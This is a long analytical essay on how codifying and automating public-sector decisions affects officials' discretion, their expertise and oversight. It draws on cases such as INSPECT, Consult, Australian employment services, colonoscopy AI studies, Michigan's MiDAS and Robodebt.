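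The paper is inconsistent about whether automation curtails discretion. Its abstract reports no empirical evidence that it does, but its conclusion refers to "the empirical evidence for the curtailment thesis". The data do not strongly support either statement. The survey measured discretion with a single item about whether the authority's "intervention policy" felt like a harness, and the item did not mention the software. The survey also compared users with non-users at one point in time, so the two groups may have differed before INSPECT arrived.

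INSPECT also left inspectors a lot to decide. It produced the verdict, but they chose what to record in the kitchen or the slaughterhouse, much as Walter's caseworker could still choose between "moderate" and "severe". A system that collected its own observations, as speed cameras do, would be a harder test. The Dutch agriculture minister stopped INSPECT's development in April 2019 because it cost too much and was badly managed, so De Boer and Raaphorst could not have followed it for long.

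### When the handover pays

INSPECT's end is a reminder that software may be able to do a task and still not be worth building. The following condition is only an illustration of the trade-off. Replacing officials with software pays if

n(w − c) > F + n·e·L.

Here n is the number of cases the software will handle in its lifetime, w is the cost of having an official decide a case, and c is the cost of having the software decide it. F is the cost of specifying the task precisely enough to automate it. The software's error rate is higher than the officials' by e, and each extra error causes a loss of L.

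Suppose a council expects to review 20,000 home-help awards before it next replaces its software. A review costs £60 with a caseworker and £10 with the software, so automation would save £1 million on reviews. But the software gets an extra 2 percent of cases wrong, at £800 each, which adds £320,000. If the council has to work out from scratch how its caseworkers decide, and this costs £900,000, the added costs total £1.22 million. That is more than the saving, so the council keeps its caseworkers. If it already has a form with scores and bands, working out the procedure might cost only £300,000. The added costs then total £620,000, and the software saves £380,000 overall.

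But codification can also hide the extra error rate, e. If the council checks the software by comparing its awards with the score, Walter's case counts as a correct decision, since his four points entitle him to nothing. Suppose the true extra error rate is 5 percent. Errors then cost £800,000, the total cost rises to £1.1 million, and automation makes a net loss of £100,000. The council may never notice, because much of that loss falls on people like Walter and does not appear in its accounts.

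As in Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, a large number of cases helps to recover F, but it cannot make up for a high error rate. Once e is above 6.25 percent in this example, the errors cost more than the £50 saved on each review, and every additional case adds to the loss. But e can also be negative, meaning that errors fall. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Some officials' decisions had left clear room for improvement, such as the decision to cut a girl's grant because she could sew.

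### Work that nobody codified

All of this assumes that somebody has to specify the task, and learned models have made that assumption doubtful. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks. They noted in a footnote that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Learned models now do both tasks, although nobody wrote down the rules for either.

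Collins has changed his criticism of AI accordingly. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) recalls that programmers in the 1980s and 1990s interviewed experts and tried to put their knowledge into code. The resulting machines failed at whatever the experts had left tacit. Neural networks can teach themselves new rules, and Collins thinks language models absorb human language in a way much closer, though not identical, to how people learn from their society. In his view, language models can fabricate an answer as fluently as they state a fact because they lack the early upbringing that gives people their moral understanding.

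The best-known evidence that AI can pick up unwritten skill at work is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an assistant to suggest replies in customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, while the best ones became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The economists think the assistant had learned from good agents' conversations and spread their practice to the others. The agents still decided what to send, so the assistant helped with their work but did not yet replace them.

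A comparable example from government is Consult, a tool the UK government built to sort answers to public consultations. The Scottish Government first used it for a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organizations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). Consult identified the main themes in the answers to each of six open questions, officials checked and refined the themes, and the tool then sorted the responses into them (Horton, 2025, *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations*).

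In their evaluation, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, gave Consult an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. This score combines precision (P), the share of the tool's labels that were right by the reviewers' standard, with recall (R), the share of the right labels that the tool found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If Consult's precision and recall were both 0.76, about a quarter of its labels would be wrong, and it would miss about a quarter of the right ones. Yet it ranked the themes by frequency almost exactly as expert reviewers did, probably because errors on individual responses largely cancelled out. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives a median review time of 23 seconds.

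In the cost condition, L is very small for a misplaced comment about lip fillers, so the Scottish Government could tolerate a large e. The same score would be alarming in a system that awarded home help. Consult also reduced F by drafting the scheme of categories itself, which officials then corrected. This was still a form of codification, but the AI did much of it.

### What learned models still need

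Defenders of the claim can reply that codification gives learned models their inputs, training labels, a measure of success, and the legal authority to act. Language models have weakened the argument about inputs, but they still cannot use what officials keep out of the files, such as the Danish caseworkers' unofficial labels.

A measure of success is harder to do without. Collins explains that a neural network learns by making guesses and having some form of supervision confirm or reject them. This is easy in chess, because the rules define what counts as winning. A program can become unbeatable by playing millions of games against itself, without anyone describing how a grandmaster sees the board. Customer support also has a usable measure, which is whether the customer's problem was solved. Home help has no measure as clear. If the woman with arthritis gets seven hours a week, her file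 may never show whether ten would have kept her out of hospital. An agency that wants to train a model on such work has to codify what a good result is, even if it doesn't codify how its caseworkers think.

General-purpose language models weaken even this requirement, because an agency can start using one without its own labels or measure of success, though it still needs such a measure to find out whether the model works. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may then rely on the developer's general tests and skip local ones. They cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched without enough testing on the questions business owners would ask. The chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

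Suitable tests for newer systems barely exist. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, looking for benchmarks that use realistic public-sector tasks, cover whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as performance. None met all their criteria. The paper also gives some support to the original claim, since it lists clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition as the features that make public-sector tasks suitable for automation, and codification tends to produce all three.

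Legal authority depends least on the technology. The Dutch law of 1990 fixed the fine regardless of circumstances. A language model could judge whether a driver's letter about a missing traffic sign gave a good excuse, but its judgment would make no difference unless parliament restored discretion and then allowed software to use it. Legislators may well find it easier to let software apply a fixed rule than to let it exercise judgment.

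*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026), a review of 21 studies from 2020 to 2025, also found stronger automation and a greater loss of discretion in highly standardized fields such as employment services. Welfare, the courts and the police kept more human judgment. But the comparison is based on very few cases outside welfare, with only four studies of employment services and one of policing.

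### Australian employment services

In Australia's employment services, codification was followed by substitution. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government contracted out help for unemployed people, completing the process in 2003. From that year it also required front-line staff to record all their dealings with jobseekers in a prescribed computer system. A questionnaire, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, estimated each person's risk of long-term unemployment, and the result largely determined how much support they could get.

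In 2018 the government began piloting an online service, which it planned to introduce more widely from mid-2022. People with the most complex problems would still have human advisers. Most others would get a job plan generated by fixed rules and report their activities through an online dashboard. If they failed to show that they were following the plan, the software would give them demerit points, and enough points would trigger a sanction. The government could automate all this without a language model because it had already codified who needed help and what jobseekers had to do in return.

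Still, the sequence does not prove that codification caused the automation. Both may have come from the same wish to control front-line staff. Considine and colleagues cite an earlier argument that the government computerized employment services in the early 2000s partly to make it harder for staff to avoid applying harsh new penalties. A government with that aim would have reason to write rules, and later to remove the people who bent them. The government also expected savings, as it had from Robodebt, its automated recovery of welfare debts.

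Part of the work still remained uncodified. The law may excuse a jobseeker who misses an obligation because of a personal crisis, but somebody has to decide what counts as one. Considine and colleagues give the example of a pet's death, which might not be a crisis if the owner had only just got the pet, but could well be one for someone who had lived alone with a dog for ten years.

Advisers had been making up for a weakness in the questionnaire. Many people did not mention mental illness, a criminal conviction, addiction or violence at home when they first answered it, so they were classed as needing less help than they did. These problems often came out later in face-to-face meetings, which led to a new classification and more support. Under the online model, a person wrongly classed as ready for work would have no such meetings. Any estimate of the questionnaire's accuracy based on the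 corrected classifications would have been too high because it included the advisers' corrections, and the extra errors would have appeared only after the advisers had gone.

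## How officials lose expertise, and what has been measured

The Australian advisers learned to spot a jobseeker's addiction or violence at home by meeting many people. An agency that moves most of those meetings online still needs advisers for the most complex cases, but gives them fewer chances to practise. Researchers have studied whether skill declines when people practise less, though mostly among doctors, accountants and programmers.

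### Four ways to lose a skill

Staff can lose a skill when they stop using it. Newcomers may never acquire it, because software now handles the easy cases their predecessors learned on. Experienced staff may leave and take their knowledge with them. An organization may also keep applying a rule after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, so nobody can tell when the rule no longer makes sense.

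Writing judgment down as rules can start most of this before any software arrives. Walter's caseworker stops practising how to judge the help a person needs if she simply accepts the form's totals. But if she works backwards from the result she wants, as the Wisconsin staff did, she keeps practising and may even teach the skill to newcomers. Detailed rules also let an agency replace experienced staff with lower-paid ones, as the Dutch student grants department did with its form processors, although it already had computers by then. Staff can also easily keep using a threshold after the reason for it has been forgotten. A later manager at Walter's council will read that five points entitle a person to five hours of help, but not why the council chose five or why it left out falls.

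However, a newcomer who has to fill in a paper form still visits the straightforward applicants and sees their kitchens, even if the form has no question about kitchens. This training ends when software decides those cases without a visit. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes a similar argument about AI in general. It argues that senior people direct AI well because they spent their careers developing the judgment to do it, and that the conditions that would produce their successors are eroding. The paper forecasts this loss of expertise but does not measure it.

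### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic analysis of what happens to people who supervise machines is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Its author, the psychologist Bainbridge, observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to eliminate the operator, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate. The operator also has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

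An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running, yet the operator has had little practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have spent a long time monitoring may now be inexperienced. They may also be worse at diagnosing faults, because people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching cannot replace this practice, because such knowledge develops through use and feedback.

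Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to see how it was running. Similarly, an official who takes over one file from a program lacks the knowledge of the client that an earlier caseworker would have built up over several visits.

Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training.

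The paper reasons from general findings about memory and control, and gives no figures for how fast operators lose their skills. The pattern it describes fits some public services, such as the Dutch child benefit service, where officials kept mainly the complicated cases. Unlike plant operators, these officials can usually take days over a decision and look up the law. But operators get alarms when a plant is failing, while officials usually get no sign that a benefits system has made a wrong award.

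### An accounting firm that lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how all four kinds of loss occurred in one organization, an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm.

The skill was fixed asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. Tax rules and accounting rules can give different figures for the same asset, and accountants have to record the difference and carry it forward each year. The regulations gave little practical guidance, so people learned the work mainly by doing it.

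In 2008 the firm introduced a highly reliable program that did these calculations and produced finished tax reports. The accountants largely stopped checking the reports, although they remained legally responsible for them, and seldom used the function that explained the program's calculations. In 2015 managers wanted a more uniform IT system, so they replaced the program with general accounting software that could not do this work.

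Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures. The old program had always done this, and one accountant admitted that staff "kind of didn't even know" about the step. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier.

One accountant with 15 years at the firm had stopped practising. Two others had arrived at about the same time as the program and had never learned the finer points. The firm had relied on one employee to attend outside training and pass on the knowledge, and that person left soon after the managers dropped the program. Nobody at the firm remembered that the missing step existed or why it did.

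Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop. Relying on the program made the work easier, so the accountants paid less attention to it and their skills declined. The task then became harder to do by hand, so they had more reason to rely on the program. Managers saw good results and did not insist on training. The loss was at least partly reversible. The accountants attended workshops and courses, worked out from old files how the program had calculated its figures, and were clearly improving by mid-2017.

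This evidence comes mostly from what staff remembered. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after the seven years, and unfamiliarity with the new software may have caused some of the trouble. The researchers found the case by chance during a wider study of automation, so it does not show how common such losses are. The lost skill did no visible harm while the old program was running, because the program worked correctly. An agency whose software makes mistakes would need the skill much sooner.

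### Doctors before and after AI

Medicine provides measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

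The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after unusually good months.

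Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although chance could explain the gap. If the gap is real, either the doctors' own performance fell by more than the AI added, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors might recover quickly, without the retraining they would need if they had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like.

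*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified this Polish study as the only direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. A later trial in Norway followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies. The Norwegian trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

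| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rates hardly changed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and appeared to keep part of that gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three less experienced doctors with the lowest initial detection rates each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The trial therefore found neither a loss nor a lasting improvement. It does not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

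*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found a gain when it looked back at six newly trained doctors, three of whom had trained with AI. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI's frequent alerts may have taught the AI-trained doctors to look more thoroughly. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it compared only three doctors with three others, and the two groups may have differed in talent or in their teachers. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, also describes that study's results as reassuring.

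These studies do not establish that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. The Polish result is a reason for concern, but the better-designed Norwegian trial did not reproduce it.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Experiments with people who are still learning give clearer results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

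The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The assistant did not make the group significantly faster. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

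The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 percent. Seven asked only conceptual questions, solved their own errors, and scored 65 percent. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable people may have chosen the methods with higher scores.

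The experiment measured a failure to learn, not the loss of an existing skill. It lasted about an hour, and nobody checked what participants remembered a month later. They were told to work as fast as possible, for a flat fee. Other research on generative AI has similar findings. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people did better with AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost it. Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, reports an experiment in which people struggled with maths problems after losing an assistant they had used for ten minutes. Such a short test reveals little about professionals with years of training.

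### Why a manager might accept the loss

If AI does erode skill, a well-informed manager might be expected to limit its use. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show mathematically that this need not happen. In their model, a worker with skill S does a share u of the work with AI and produces

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u.

The first term is what the worker produces alone. In the second, α is what the AI adds whoever uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ makes each further use less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill changes over time according to

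dS/dt = κ[S_max(1 − u) − S],

where S_max is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. In the long run, skill settles at S_max(1 − u), so someone who does half of the work with AI ends up with half of their potential.

Suppose S_max, α, β and γ are all 1, κ is 0.3 a year, and the manager discounts future output by 10 percent a year. The manager's best choice is then to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11 percent at first, then settles 1.6 percent below its original level as skill declines. A manager who foresees this can still prefer it, because the gains come first. A more impatient manager, who discounts future output by 30 percent a year, would use AI for a quarter of the work. Output would rise by 19 percent at first, then settle 6 percent below its original level.

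Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where AI leaves the worker worse off than having no AI, either because the manager is more short-sighted than the worker or because the manager ignores the skill's value to the worker. A public manager who has to meet this year's budget and expects to change jobs in three years has a similar incentive to favor the short term.

For oversight, the fall in skill matters more than the fall in output. Under the impatient manager, output drops by 6 percent and skill by 25 percent. An agency that tracks only completed cases would therefore underestimate how far its ability to check the software has fallen. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which extends the model to whole cohorts of workers, adds that no individual's output shows that a cohort has stopped learning. It recommends periodically testing people without AI.

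Caosun and Aral assume in their model that AI erodes skill, so the model is not evidence that it does. They also assume that people learn nothing from working with AI, which does not fit the programmers who asked for explanations or the doctors who trained with AI and later did better without it. They do cite evidence of decline, including a year-long study of cancer specialists whose judgment gradually dulled, which the researchers called "intuition rust".

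### What is known about public officials

No one seems to have made a comparable measurement among public officials, such as testing how well caseworkers decide cases unaided before and after their agency introduces software. De Boer and Raaphorst surveyed Dutch inspectors about how much discretion they felt they had, but did not test how well the inspectors judged a kitchen or a slaughterhouse.

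One obstacle is that decisions about home help, unlike colonoscopy findings, have no clear right answer. Researchers would have to ask several experienced assessors to judge each case independently, and the assessors might disagree.

The indirect evidence from welfare offices does not suggest that officials lose expertise quickly. In the years after the software's launch, some Colorado eligibility workers still understood the rules well enough to work around its errors. But many of them had presumably learned the job before the software arrived, like the former manual operators on whom Bainbridge thought the automated plants depended. Workers who learned the job after the launch would be a better test.

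The accounting firm is the closest to a benefits office of the settings researchers have studied, because its staff applied complicated law to individual files and used rule-based software for years. Its experience suggests that officials are most likely to forget steps that the software performs without showing them, and that an agency may not notice the loss until something changes.

The colonoscopy results apply less well to officials. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is mainly a visual skill, whereas a caseworker has to weigh what people tell her, what they leave out and what the law allows. The doctors also still carried out every examination themselves, with or without AI, so an official whose software decides whole cases loses far more practice than they did. The lack of any clear loss in Norway is therefore only weak evidence that such officials would keep their skills, though it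 is more relevant to a caseworker who does every assessment and only sees a suggested score.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is most relevant to new recruits. A trainee who lets a language model draft each assessment may learn as little as the programmers who let it write their code. The trainee might be worse off, because faulty code often produces an error message and a faulty assessment does not. But people learn casework over years, with colleagues and clients to correct them, and an experiment that gave programmers an hour with an unfamiliar software library cannot capture that.

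How much expertise officials lose therefore depends largely on which part of the job the software takes over. If a council uses software to calculate the hours but still sends a caseworker to every home, its caseworkers keep most of the practice that builds judgment. They lose much of that practice if an online form replaces the visit, and welfare agencies that also cut staff lose experienced people.

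### Time for the difficult cases

The main counter-argument is that routine work teaches experienced officials little, and that software which takes it over would give them more time for cases that need judgment, so they would get better at handling them. Losing a skill also does no harm if nobody needs it any more, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge.

The argument depends on how the agency uses the time saved. Suppose ten caseworkers each handle 160 simple assessments a year, which take three hours each, and 40 difficult ones, which take twelve. Software then takes over the simple cases, which had filled half of their time. If the agency keeps all ten, each still has 40 difficult cases but can spend 24 hours on each one. If it keeps only five, each has 80 difficult cases and still only twelve hours for each. The five who remain get twice as much practice with difficult cases, but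 their clients get no extra attention, and a newcomer has to start with a difficult case.

The accounting firm's program saved a lot of time, and the accountants were more satisfied with their work. One of their colleagues thought automation could give people time to understand the subject more deeply. In fixed asset accounting the opposite happened, because the accountants used the time for other tasks. They may have become better at those tasks, but the study did not measure this.

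Handling simple cases may also help officials judge difficult ones. A caseworker who has visited many people with ordinary arthritis is better placed to notice when someone's difficulties do not fit the diagnosis. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. None of the studies described here tested whether experts who see only difficult cases do better or worse than those who see a mixture. The answer may differ between a newcomer and someone with twenty years' experience.

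The software also has to identify which cases are difficult. A jobseeker whom the Australian questionnaire had wrongly classed as ready for work would get none of the extra time for difficult cases, because the software would have sorted that person with the easy ones.

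## Removing staff and contact with cases: Indiana, Michigan and Robodebt

Skilled officials cannot catch errors in cases they never see. Between 2006 and 2019, three governments reduced the contact between officials and the people they made decisions about. Indiana stopped assigning caseworkers to follow each application from start to finish. Michigan accused people of fraud without an official looking at the file, and Australia stopped investigating debts before demanding repayment. Courts, auditors and a royal commission later examined what went wrong, mostly to establish who was to blame and who should pay. Only the Australian inquiry produced much evidence of what front-line officials knew at the time.

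### Indiana's call centres

Indiana's local welfare offices used to handle applications in their own ways, and applicants dealt with a caseworker who knew their file. In 2006 the state hired IBM to modernize the system under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract (*State v. International Business Machines Corp*, Indiana Supreme Court, 2016).

By its own account, IBM replaced "myriad local, ad-hoc processes" with the state's first standard procedures for handling cases. It listed as one benefit that the new system "eliminated the need for one-on-one caseworker/client relationships". People applied for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits through call centres, the internet and fax machines. Tasks that one caseworker used to handle went into a queue for whichever worker was free.

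Applicants soon complained of long waits and lost documents, according to Louisville Public Media (2017). The state's own list of dozens of problems, summarized by the Indianapolis Business Journal, also included delays in meeting applicants, poor communication and high staff turnover. Dividing the work could turn a small mistake into a lost benefit. If a payslip goes missing, a caseworker who discussed it with the applicant last week will probably remember it and ask for another copy, while a worker new to the case sees only that the applicant has failed to send a document.

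The Indiana evidence shows the kinds of failure more clearly than how often they happened. IBM described the project as "on track" for an error rate below 5 percent in certain programs, but this was a supplier's forecast about its own work, and it fits poorly with the state's complaints. The error rate could also be low despite many wrongful denials if reviewers checked only the benefits that the state paid out.

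Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract in late 2009, less than three years after it began, and the state and IBM sued each other in 2010. In 2012 a trial judge, David Dreyer, found that the state had not proved a serious enough breach of contract, and blamed "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract*, 2012). The Indiana Supreme Court disagreed about the breach in 2016. A lower court then awarded damages to the state, not to the applicants, of $128 million, or $78.2 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019).

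Indiana first lost information, one of the four parts of oversight capacity (with expertise, time and authority), because no single official knew the whole case any more. The delays suggest that staff were also short of time. High turnover may have reduced the offices' expertise too, but that loss would have come from people leaving, not from software taking over their work. No one seems to have tested what the remaining staff could do.

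### Michigan's fraud findings

Adjudicators at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide whether someone who had been overpaid benefits had committed fraud or made a mistake. This is partly a judgment about the person's intent. In October 2013 the agency handed much of this work to a rule-based system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could in itself be a good thing, since computers are cheaper and more consistent. But he thought the state had "cast too big a net" and was catching innocent people. Giest and Klievink (2022) found in *More than a digital system* that the agency also let go roughly a third of the employees who dealt directly with citizens.

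MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. In all, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its findings in two batches. The first contained cases that the computer had decided alone, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the exact counts. The second contained most of the rest, in which staff had played some part, and the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures.

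| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93.5% | 47.5% |

The second review, of roughly 28,000 cases, was only about half finished. The final share of findings reversed could have been anywhere from about 25 percent, if the agency upheld every remaining finding, to about 73 percent, if it reversed them all. Even at the higher figure, findings by the computer alone were wrong more often.

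But the figures do not show that staff involvement caused the difference. The agency did not divide the cases at random, so the ones that reached an official may have contained more real fraud. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a quick approval. Both reviews covered only people the agency had accused, so they do not measure how much fraud it missed. The agency was also reviewing its own work in both.

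The 47.5 percent still gives reason to doubt that putting an official into the process will be enough. In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged a claimant's quarterly wages. Someone who worked for five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have worked for all thirteen weeks of the quarter and to have hidden the income while claiming benefits. The main source of error was therefore a calculation method that the agency used even when staff were involved. The staff may have missed the flaw, or seen it and felt bound to follow the method. The counts fit either explanation, so they are not evidence that the staff had lost any skill.

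Claimants could appeal, but only if they knew they had been accused. Michigan's state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not given people adequate notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Two months earlier, the auditor had found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). That figure alone could overstate the error rate, because innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, but the review of 22,427 cases, which did not depend on appeals, found nearly the same rate.

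According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the review followed pressure from federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin. The agency had stopped the fully automated findings after 22 months and left such decisions to trained staff. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that those affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

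No official took part in the fully automated findings, so it makes little sense to ask which part of oversight capacity was weakest there. Where staff did take part, they most obviously lacked information. A quarterly total does not show which weeks a person worked, so somebody had to ask. Staff were probably short of time too. In a September 2014 report cited by Government Technology, the firm CSG found that older cases made up a third of the agency's workload and expected the backlog to continue. Giest and Klievink report that, after the criticism, the agency created new roles to oversee the system and its data.

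### How Robodebt turned correct figures into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services operated it through the benefits service Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law.

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what she actually earns each fortnight. Employers reported pay to the tax office by the year, and the employment dates they gave could be as vague as "this financial year", so the two sets of figures often disagreed. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials used to pick about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and,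 if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

Robodebt replaced this investigation with software that divided the income an employer reported by the number of fortnights in the period. The software assumed that the person had earned this average in every fortnight.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year. She then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly declaring that she earned nothing in those months. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without exact dates, so the software spreads it over all 26 fortnights and calculates an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

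| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her real income | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | not claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates that Mia was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10 percent penalty the department could add, the debt would be A$6,435. She actually owes nothing. Her employer's figure and her own were both correct.

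Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period. Before Robodebt, officials used it only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that it matched their real income. Robodebt applied it automatically whenever the person did not supply better information.

### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The department moved the work of checking from its officers to the people it suspected. Recipients had to explain discrepancies from as long as five years earlier, although the department had advised them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Managers told compliance officers to direct anyone who still reached them by phone to the website. The projected savings depended on keeping officials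 out of the process. Davy's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* contrasts this with Australia's newer home-care tool, for which an assessor still interviews the older person at home.

Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 letters a week from September 2016, about the number of files it had once reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission noted that the earlier reviews had already covered the largest discrepancies and had probably recovered most of the money. The new cases were weaker on average, and they received less scrutiny.

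A pilot in 2015 had shown that many people were unlikely to respond, as about 60 percent of those in it did not, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some had moved house since they last claimed. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amounts.

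The department had evidence that averaging was inaccurate before the programme started. In 2014 its own analysts compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. A difference could be small, so the figure does not mean that 95 percent of the people owed nothing, but it should have ruled out averaging as a substitute for manual calculation.

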